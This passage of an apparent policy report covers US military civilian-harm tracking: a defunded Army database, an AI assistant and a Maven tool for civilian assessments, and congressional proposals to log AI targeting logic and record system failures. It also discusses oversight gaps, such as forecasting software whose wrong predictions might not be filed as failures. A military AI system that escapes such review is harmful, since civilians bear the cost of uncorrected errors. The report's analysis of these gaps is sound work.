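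It is hard to know how many deaths the programme prevented or the cuts caused. Congress's audit office recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the programme's effect, but the Pentagon disagreed. Even counts of immediate deaths conflict. CBS News reported in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) that the Pentagon acknowledged its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting people killed in strikes on boats. Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths from the American campaign in Yemen alone.

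### A missing database and a faster assistant

The Army was developing a database to store reports and investigations of civilian harm in one format so that commands could learn from them. The DoD Office of Inspector General described the database in one place as on track for first use on 1 October 2025, and in another as unusable in testing. Both could be true if the project was on schedule but worked badly. The Army then stopped funding it. The Center was to use the database for three of its nine purposes under the law.

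The Center built a prototype AI assistant by adding civilian harm data to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already uses. In one exercise, the assistant cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97%, so ten hours of work would take 18 minutes. Several Army units have asked for access. The Center also used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands more complete information about the civilians in an area. A defence official said that this provided a "better layer of protection".

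Staff could use the time saved to call an engineer or check the age of a repair estimate. The force could also use it to approve more attacks with the same number of people. The 97% figure measures speed, not accuracy, and there is no public evidence that the assistant forecasts disease or lost services. Without the database, the Center also has less information about past mistakes to use in correcting the assistant.

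Reports from outside the military could fill part of the gap if someone receives them. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no procedure for accepting it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send its reports to the Center. In May, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions in the Iran war, the head of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in that war.

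### Proposals for reform

Members of Congress have proposed several rules for military AI, mostly through the annual defence bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee's version would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee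 also wants staff to learn how to question and override a system's output.

The House version would cover more of the planning process by extending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that helps people choose targets or plan missions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." The directive could then cover forecasting tools, even though they don't fire weapons.

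None of the Senate bills that Just Security reviewed systematically requires an assessment of an AI system's potential harm to civilians before a force starts using it. They also do not require a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm. In *Questions for Congress* (November 2026), Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn urged members to ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and what safeguards exist for civilians. On delayed harm, members could ask how many days the forecasts cover and who checks them against what happened.

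Other states have already accepted some general commitments. The 2022 declaration on explosive weapons, for which Article 36, Human Rights Watch and other groups campaigned, commits governments to assess damage and learn from it as far as feasible, and to share data on direct and indirect effects on civilians where feasible and appropriate. Those qualifications allow armed forces to do little. In a June briefing on military AI, Human Rights Watch (2026) drew on its research into Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza.

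Allies met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The United States helped found the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

A repository of system failures would help with delayed harm only if its rules defined failure broadly enough to include wrong forecasts from software that worked as designed. Suppose such software predicts 5 deaths in 3 days for the invented city, and 176 people die over two months. Staff might not file a report, because the software didn't malfunction. A rule requiring them to compare each forecast with the number of days the pumps were actually idle would catch the error, even if nobody could count the deaths.
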